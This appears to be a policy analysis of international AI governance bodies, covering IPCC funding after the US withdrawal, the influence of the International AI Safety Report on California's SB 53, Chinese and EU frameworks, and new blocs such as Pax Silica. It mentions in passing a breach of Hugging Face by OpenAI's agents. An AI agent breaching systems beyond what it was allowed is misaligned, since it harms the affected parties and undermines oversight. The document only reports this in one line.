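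In studies of organisational death, an organisation can count as alive even if it holds only one plenary meeting every ten years. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) applied a stricter standard to 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with each other at least as much as their wealth, distance and historical ties would predict. If it kept meeting but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a "zombie", meaning that it existed without functioning. She counted it as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive.

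About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had real authority over policy and were in cities where skilled people wanted to work. The Caribbean trade organisation Caricom, for example, had trouble filling senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana, after living conditions there worsened. Gray measured each city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its staff there.

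The study shows that survival figures greatly overstate how many organisations are doing their job. But trade is a rough measure of what a secretariat achieves, since a war or a recession can reduce trade whatever the staff do. The study also did not test withdrawals, so it cannot show whether losing a powerful member turns a working organisation into a zombie.

The method would be hard to apply to AI safety, which has no equivalent of trade statistics. In a later policy brief, Gray proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, and added a category for organisations that have changed. That category would suit the network of AI safety institutes, which still meets but has moved towards measurement methods. Most other AI bodies are too new to have much past record.

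### The IPCC's money

The IPCC depends on a trust fund made up entirely of voluntary contributions (EnviroNews Nigeria, *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*). Most of the money pays for people from developing countries and former communist economies to attend meetings. The scientists who write the reports are volunteers, so the IPCC costs only about $9 million a year to run (Inside Climate News, *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*).

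On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, and the Irish news site Gript reported that the IPCC was among them. The IPCC had begun losing US funding before the order. Inside Climate News found that its trust fund had lost roughly 30% of its value in recent years because of that loss and uneven support from other countries.

The IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million, according to a fundraising paper for its March session (IPCC, 2026). Its cash fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million over the year. The secretariat also projected what would happen by 2029 if contributions stayed at the 2025 level.

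| Spending plan | What it involves | Cash in the fund if contributions stay the same | Average rise in contributions needed to cover spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | All meetings in person, full editing and translation | Gone by the end of 2028 | 116% |
| Significant cuts | Many meetings online, only summaries and glossaries translated | 3.7 million francs at the end of 2029 | 72% |
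| Severe cuts | All meetings online, no editing, translation or printing | 12.5 million francs at the end of 2029 | 14% |

The IPCC can survive without more money, but only by doing less. The cuts would mainly affect countries that rely on the fund to send people to meetings and readers who need translations. The secretariat has already reduced travel and left a post vacant.

Other governments had not filled the gap by mid-2026. The IPCC told delegates at the 2026 climate talks in Bonn that it had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The 2025 shortfall was 3.1 million francs, which any large European government could have paid alone. But contributions are voluntary and come from many countries, so each government can wait for another to pay.

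The UN climate convention, a separate body that organises the negotiations, did better. Its members raised its core budget by 10% for 2026 and 2027, to €81.5 million, and China's share rose from 15% to 20%, ThePrint reported. That budget gives each country a set share, so members had to discuss who would pay more. The agreement still assigned 22% to the United States, so it did not guarantee that all the money would arrive.

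### Its authors and its timetable

The withdrawal did much less damage to the IPCC's scientific staff. Inside Climate News reported that about 50 American authors and reviewers were still taking part in spring 2026 and that their meetings were going ahead as planned. In October 2025, an IPCC budget document still listed the United States among four governments giving in-kind support to the IPCC's data centre (IPCC, 2025).

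The IPCC's timetable is in much worse shape, but the American withdrawal does not explain why. Governments have argued since early 2024 over when to publish the next three main reports. One group wants all of them in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the strongest supporters of publishing the reports on climate impacts and on reducing emissions later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Supporters of a slower schedule object to squeezing the work into less than three years and to tying the science to a political deadline (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026).

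The dispute began under Biden, when the United States was still a full participant, and continued after the country left. In October 2026 governments failed to agree for the sixth meeting in a row. They also failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the reporting cycle, so the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session.

Early on 4 December, at a resumed online session, the IPCC approved a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea called the agreement a sign of the IPCC's resilience. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs its work on physical climate science, said the official announcement was "misleading" because work could continue only "under very difficult conditions".

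Vautard's view fits the evidence better. A budget permits the IPCC to spend money, but governments still have to contribute it. Skea himself warned in April that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. They missed that deadline, so at least one report will probably come too late for the stocktake.

The IPCC's experience does not fit the theory that members unite after an outlier leaves very well. Losing the United States left the body with less money and made it no easier to run, because the remaining governments were divided over a different issue and the consensus rule let a few of them block a decision.

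### Organisations with programmes to run

A withdrawal does more direct harm when an organisation delivers services. Until the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) at the end of 1996, it provided a quarter of the budget of the organisation, which supports industry in poorer countries. UNIDO cut staff and restructured. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas present this as a case of members banding together. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money.

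Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more countries, including France and Denmark, had left by 2017, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. They say that most withdrawals do not spread, but that other states are more likely to leave after a powerful one does. UNIDO survived, but a study that ended a few years after the American exit would have missed these later withdrawals.

The World Health Organization (WHO), which the United States left in January 2026, has the same weakness on a larger scale. It runs health programmes as well as publishing guidance, so losing money reduces what it can do for patients and health ministries. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect lower American contributions to reduce both its programmes and its knowledge.

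They also see a possible benefit, since the remaining members agreed on a pandemic treaty that might have been impossible if the United States had taken part. This is speculation about negotiations that never took place, and they acknowledge that the treaty may cover fewer countries as a result. Even if they are right, an easier agreement does not replace the funding that clinics have lost.

### What carries over to AI

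The statistical studies cover formal organisations that states set up by treaty, with a secretariat and regular meetings. The OECD is one, but the International AI Safety Report, the AI summits and the network of institutes are not, and the Scientific Panel is part of the UN. The results are therefore a rough guide to the AI bodies, and individual cases are probably more informative than the averages.

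A scientific review should be among the easier bodies to rescue, because it costs little and its authors can continue without their government. The IPCC's American scientists did stay, but its voluntary donors did not fill even a gap of a few million francs. The Scientific Panel also relies on voluntary donors, so it could face the same problem. The International AI Safety Report has one main sponsor, so governments are less likely to wait for one another to pay. If the finding about founders applies to AI bodies, that report would suffer most from losing Britain, and the network of institutes would suffer most from losing the United States.

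Governments do not negotiate the publication date of each AI review, so they cannot deadlock over it and delay the review, as they have done with the IPCC's climate reports.

The United States stayed out of UNESCO for about 20 years the first time it left and five the second, and UNESCO could wait for it to return. In AI, five years would cover several generations of models, so the chance that a later American government will return is much less reassuring for a body that has to follow current systems than for one that protects historic buildings.

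Climate and AI reviews differ most in who holds the evidence. Climate researchers in many countries can work from public records of temperature, sea level and emissions, and can check one another's results. Much of the evidence about frontier models is held by a few companies, most of them American. Another government could fairly easily replace American money for an AI review, but it could not replace that evidence. If the United States left the network of institutes, or discouraged its companies from working with foreign reviewers, the remaining experts could still meet and publish on schedule while knowing less and less about the systems they assess.

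## Whether the AI bodies change what states and companies do

The table compares the six AI bodies by the features that matter most when a government objects.

| Body | Legal basis | Who decides | Who pays | Secretariat | US position | Output | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley agreement and British rules | The chair | Britain and Mila supply staff; no published budget | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Left the advisory panel by February 2026 | Full editions, key updates | Britain leaving with no new sponsor |
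| Scientific Panel | UN General Assembly resolution | The 40 experts, by broad consensus | Existing UN resources, voluntary donors | UN technology office with ITU and UNESCO | Voted against appointing the members | Annual report, thematic briefs | The General Assembly ending its mandate, or lack of money |
| Global Dialogue | Same resolution | Co-chairs write the summary; no binding decisions | Existing UN resources, voluntary donors | ITU and UNESCO | Sent an adviser to speak | Co-chairs' summary | No new mandate after May 2027 |
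| Reporting framework | Voluntary G7 code | Each organisation writes its own answers | OECD | OECD | No public objection | Company reports | Companies no longer filing |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Informal membership | Members publish what they agree on | Member institutes | Britain coordinates | Active member | Joint tests, guidance | Members no longer contributing |
| AI summits | The host's invitation | Each government chooses whether to sign | The host | None permanent | Refused in Paris, signed in New Delhi | Declarations, company pledges | No government offering to host |

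The United States could not end any of these bodies by leaving, although its departure would badly weaken the network. The International AI Safety Report continued because its chair controls the text and another government employs most of the staff. The Scientific Panel needed only a majority in the General Assembly. The Global Dialogue had no negotiated text in 2026 for a delegation to block. The Dialogue's funding is less secure, however, because the UN gave it no new regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

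The other three have had an easier test. The United States has not objected to the reporting framework, and the network may have avoided an objection by changing its name and focusing on measurement. A refusal at one summit does not bind the next host, so the summits continued after Paris, though their subject changed.

Most of these features protect a body by keeping its work non-binding on governments, so its influence has to be shown separately from its survival. Below, a claim of influence is "documented" if an official text names the body or visibly uses its work, "plausible" if the body could credibly have had that influence but other explanations fit about as well, and "unsupported" if the claim rests only on timing or assertion.

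### From the International AI Safety Report to California law

The clearest effect is in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to limit catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits. He agreed that safety rules were necessary but wanted them based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and how they were developing. He then asked three research leaders to prepare one.

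The International AI Safety Report had a documented effect on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write there that they "build directly upon" the international report in describing what AI can do and what could go wrong. They adopt its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and quote its account of the evidence dilemma at length. Bengio reviewed their draft.

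Bommasani and colleagues also recommended policy, which Bengio's rules forbid the International AI Safety Report from doing. They argued that if evidence is scarce, governments should favour rules that produce more of it, such as public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. Bengio's report was useful in California without making recommendations because others had a mandate to make them.

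Legislators also used the International AI Safety Report directly. SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, came before an Assembly committee in July 2025. The committee's staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), quotes the evidence dilemma on its first page and later sets out the three categories. Its use of the quotation is slightly one-sided, because it presents the passage as an answer to critics who think the evidence is too thin for regulation, while the passage warns just as much against acting too early.

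Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, thanked him in the announcement for convening the working group (Governor of California, 2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the group in its opening findings but does not name the International AI Safety Report. The findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues had listed the same three dangers when they summarised the International AI Safety Report. The findings omit that report's third category, systemic risks.

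The categories also lost their legal force before the bill became law. The July version would have required developers to describe how they test for risks from "malfunctions, misuse" and models that evade control. The final law mentions these categories only in its findings, which impose no requirements.

The International AI Safety Report's influence on legislators' reasoning is therefore documented, but its influence on the duties in SB 53 is only plausible. Tanner and colleagues record a July 2026 discussion that traced the law's incident provisions to both the California report and the International AI Safety Report. But the duties also had strong domestic sources. SB 1047 had already proposed written safety protocols, and Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a few weeks before the international report's first full edition came out. According to Wiener's office, the bill turned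 developers' existing voluntary commitments into law. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order.

Opponents of SB 53 probably had more effect on its final terms than any international body. The committee's September analysis lists the concessions:

- no compulsory independent audits, which an earlier version would have started in 2030
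- the strictest duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million
- a maximum penalty of $1 million, down from $10 million
- confidential summaries for the state, instead of published assessments, of the risks from models that companies use internally

Even so, California's law partly replaces the duty to report safety test results to the federal government, which Trump ended. The law requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The International AI Safety Report supplied part of the argument for the law.

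Seven other states have introduced similar bills that borrow language from the California and New York laws, according to the German Marshall Fund. Of the nine bills, Democrats and Republicans proposed four each, and one had sponsors from both parties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition and the summits' turn away from safety. Bengio's report deserves only a little of the credit for these later bills, since a legislator in Michigan can copy California's law without reading the report.

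SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions in light of new evidence and widely accepted standards. If the network's testing guides become widely accepted standards, they could affect legal duties in the state where many frontier developers are based.

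### Chinese rules and institutions

The claim about China is bolder but has much less evidence to support it. In the same discussion, held under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous, participants said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and are prompting work to track those risks. Tanner and colleagues do not name the law in their summary.

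China's most detailed official statement on AI risk uses different categories. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national standards committee TC260, divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its application, and secondary effects on society. The framework is not law. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

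The framework somewhat resembles the International AI Safety Report. Its first version, from 2024, covered inherent and application risks. The second, from September 2025, added wider effects such as those on employment, eight months after the report had treated systemic risks as a category. But anyone listing the dangers of AI would probably include employment eventually, so the report may not have prompted the addition.

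The people who follow the framework most closely do not trace it to Bengio's International AI Safety Report. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) say that Chinese government bodies, laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, produced the second version mainly for a domestic audience. Their article does not mention Bengio's report. Singer was well placed to notice a connection, since he was a lead writer of the California report and Bengio and colleagues list him as a contributor to their 2026 edition. Xinhua's official notice of the third version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), links the series to China's own Global AI Governance Initiative.

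The claim about Chinese law is therefore unsupported as stated, but the weaker claim that Chinese specialists draw on international safety research is plausible. *ChinAI #343* describes a Chinese policy report, written partly by people from two ministries, that cites German research on how users get around models' safeguards. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, tested 15 coding models for both malfunction and misuse, although those labels may be the newsletter's. Influence also runs the other way, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report highlighted the second Chinese framework, according to China Daily.

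There is stronger evidence that the summits and the first AI safety institutes changed something in China. After the Bletchley summit and the creation of the American and British institutes, a group of internationally connected Chinese experts developed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment explains that they wanted a body that could join global discussions of frontier risks while fitting China's domestic politics. Given this timing and stated purpose, the summits and institutes probably did influence the group, though that influence dates from before the American retreat.

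### The EU code and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report may have influenced the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025. The code helps developers comply with the AI Act, which requires the Commission's AI Office to take international approaches into account in such codes. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the first full report, was a vice-chair. They could easily have carried the same ideas into both texts. This does not show that any particular duty in the code came from the report, because both also drew on companies' frameworks and the same research literature.

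No legislature is known to have based a law on the findings of the UN's Scientific Panel. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the panel's first report is five months old, and SB 53 became law eight months after the first full International AI Safety Report appeared.

The panel may already have influenced what diplomats discuss. Participants in the July 2026 discussion thought its report had extended the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building into safety and security. They also thought different forums were converging on similar risks, partly because of the two scientific reviews. The participants work on AI governance and may overrate the importance of documents in their field, but their impressions make an effect on the agenda plausible.

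### Companies' safety frameworks

Some companies published safety frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments, and SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The commitments may have contributed to the law by prompting companies to publish frameworks. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the commitments more likely spread an existing practice to other firms. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises when it was written.

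The OECD's reporting framework has had a documented but modest effect on companies, some of which found gaps in their own procedures while filling in the form. No developer is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of an answer it gave the OECD.

### The American moves of 2026

The US federal government returned to some AI safety work in 2026, and the evidence suggests that domestic security concerns, rather than the international bodies, prompted the return. Trump's order of June 2026 on frontier models gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse through which companies can coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. An administration responding to the International AI Safety Report would more naturally have turned to NIST, which already belonged to the network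 and tested models for a wider range of risks.

The timing also suggests that the international bodies did not drive US policy. In July 2025, two months before Bengio's warning to the Security Council, the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products, a measure none of the international bodies had asked for.

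It is less clear whether a particular cyber incident prompted the order. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was still recent news in late July, so it probably came too late to have prompted the order. General concern about AI-assisted hacking is a better explanation than any single event.

American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so they knew its findings on AI-assisted cyberattacks. But the US government has its own intelligence on hacking and direct access to unreleased models, so it had little need for a review of published research to learn about the problem. The claim that the international bodies caused the partial return is unsupported. In technical work, the influence went mostly the other way, from CAISI's draft guidance to the network's first guide.

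### The case for treating the bodies as buffers

A written assessment of the evidence can remain useful after the government that helped produce it leaves office. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out days after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and California could still use it that summer. The revocation immediately ended a legal duty, but the published review remained available, and the federal government's later refusal to back the series did not make that edition less useful.

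Public reviews also offset the dominance of industry in AI research. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke argues that company funding pulls research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. He calls the Scientific Panel the first global institution to try to address this. The panel can tell governments where research is lacking, though it cannot commission the studies itself.

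A second argument is that such reviews give other jurisdictions material for their own laws. A state legislature has few specialists on frontier AI, and a committee analyst has little time to read the research. An assessment by nearly 100 experts, with disagreements marked, saves the analyst that work and is harder for a lobbyist to dismiss as one scientist's opinion. This benefit is largest when a national government stops providing its own advice, but it depends on someone using the material. California had a legislature that wanted to act, a governor who had asked for evidence, and the developers in the state. Few other places have all three.

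The third argument is that if a body keeps functioning, a state that stopped taking part can return to it. The network is the best example. Because it continued while the United States skipped its 2025 joint tests, American officials could resume work there without negotiating a new agreement, although the network's focus changed as they returned.

State governments can also stay involved when the national government does not. The German Marshall Fund suggests that European officials work with the offices that enforce the California and New York laws, as well as through the network and the writing group of the International AI Safety Report. US states cannot make treaties or share classified test results, but they can compare incident reports and definitions. California and New York already coordinate on what counts as an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues.

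### The case against

The most basic objection is that none of the bodies has authority over developers. A scientific panel can describe a dangerous model but cannot inspect it, stop its release or fine the company. Its advice can still have an effect if it reaches someone with legal power, as happened in California. But the bodies then depend on a willing government, which a national retreat removes. California could act because American states have powers of their own. In a country with a single national legislature, there might have been no other lawmakers to persuade.

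A related objection is that most of the computing power is in the United States and China. Companies train frontier models on very large clusters of chips, and the government with authority over a cluster can require its operator to report or limit what runs there. The Scientific Panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If every other government agreed on a rule for training runs, it would cover only about a tenth of that computing power. Camelli and de Mooij, citing ITU, report that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have none.

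The share of known supercomputers is an imperfect measure, since it leaves out secret clusters and doesn't show how owners use their machines. The stronger reply is that developers also need customers. The EU can set conditions for models that companies sell in Europe, wherever they trained them, and California can regulate firms that do business there. Market access gives other governments leverage over released models, but much less over models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the state about in writing.

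Critics can also argue that development aims are displacing safety. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations for the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs found no area of convergence on safe AI. New UN activity also favors development. In July 2026 ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

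This criticism is fair for the Dialogue but weaker for the system as a whole. Governments need trained staff and computing power to test a model, so some spending on development is also spending on safety. At ITU's summit that month, CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating models. The scientific reviews have also continued to cover severe risks, and the Scientific Panel devoted its first brief to loss of control. The main danger is competition for money, because a small UN budget for AI could go to internet access and training long before it paid for anyone to examine a frontier model.

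The last objection is that international activity lets governments appear to act. A minister can attend a summit and sign a declaration without having to explain why no rule followed. Camelli and de Mooij count 2,220 AI governance initiatives by November 2025, with basic questions of oversight still unresolved.

California offers the best reply to the objection that governments request expert reports to postpone decisions. Governor Newsom vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, and asked for an expert report, but a year later he signed another, SB 53. The report had given supporters proposals that he had requested himself, which made a second veto harder to justify. A sceptic could answer that SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, so the delay still served the earlier bill's opponents. Both points are reasonable, and nobody can know what would have happened without the veto.

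Most countries have no frontier developers and were unlikely to pass strong laws on training frontier models, so attending a meeting in Geneva displaced very little regulation. The objection is more serious for the United States, China and the larger European states, which have companies to regulate and can point to dialogues and voluntary networks when asked why they have not done more.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

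Governments that lose interest in universal bodies can also join groups led by one of the two main AI powers. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and El Salvador, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed its principles separately.

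Pax Silica's declaration is not binding, but the initiative has money to distribute, unlike the Global Dialogue. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million for a system that speeds up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with ports and customs in Panama. Several participants in the July discussion doubted that this matched the initiative's ambitions and complained that it had no public plan.

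China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that autumn's APEC summit. *AI Safety in China #23* reported that details were still sparse then. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China presents it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability. Participants in the July discussion noted that the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones, and that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

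Neither group does the work of the safety bodies. Pax Silica deals with supply chains and does not assess models, so it hardly competes with the Scientific Panel or the network. Membership in Pax Silica has not prevented governments from supporting stronger safety texts. The Netherlands joined in June and signed the Paris Call in November. El Salvador joined Pax Silica days before its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue.

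Pax Silica could still affect the universal bodies indirectly. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up an Anthropic release, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A government that depends on Washington for chips and models may hesitate to back an international rule that Washington dislikes.

The World AI Cooperation Organization overlaps more with the UN's work, because it offers the help building capacity that most governments in the Global Dialogue said they wanted. China says the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, so it has a reason to present the organization and the UN as complementary. But a small foreign ministry may have only one or two officials working on AI. If the Shanghai organization offers them training and computing power while the UN offers another discussion, they are likely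 to spend more of their time on its work.
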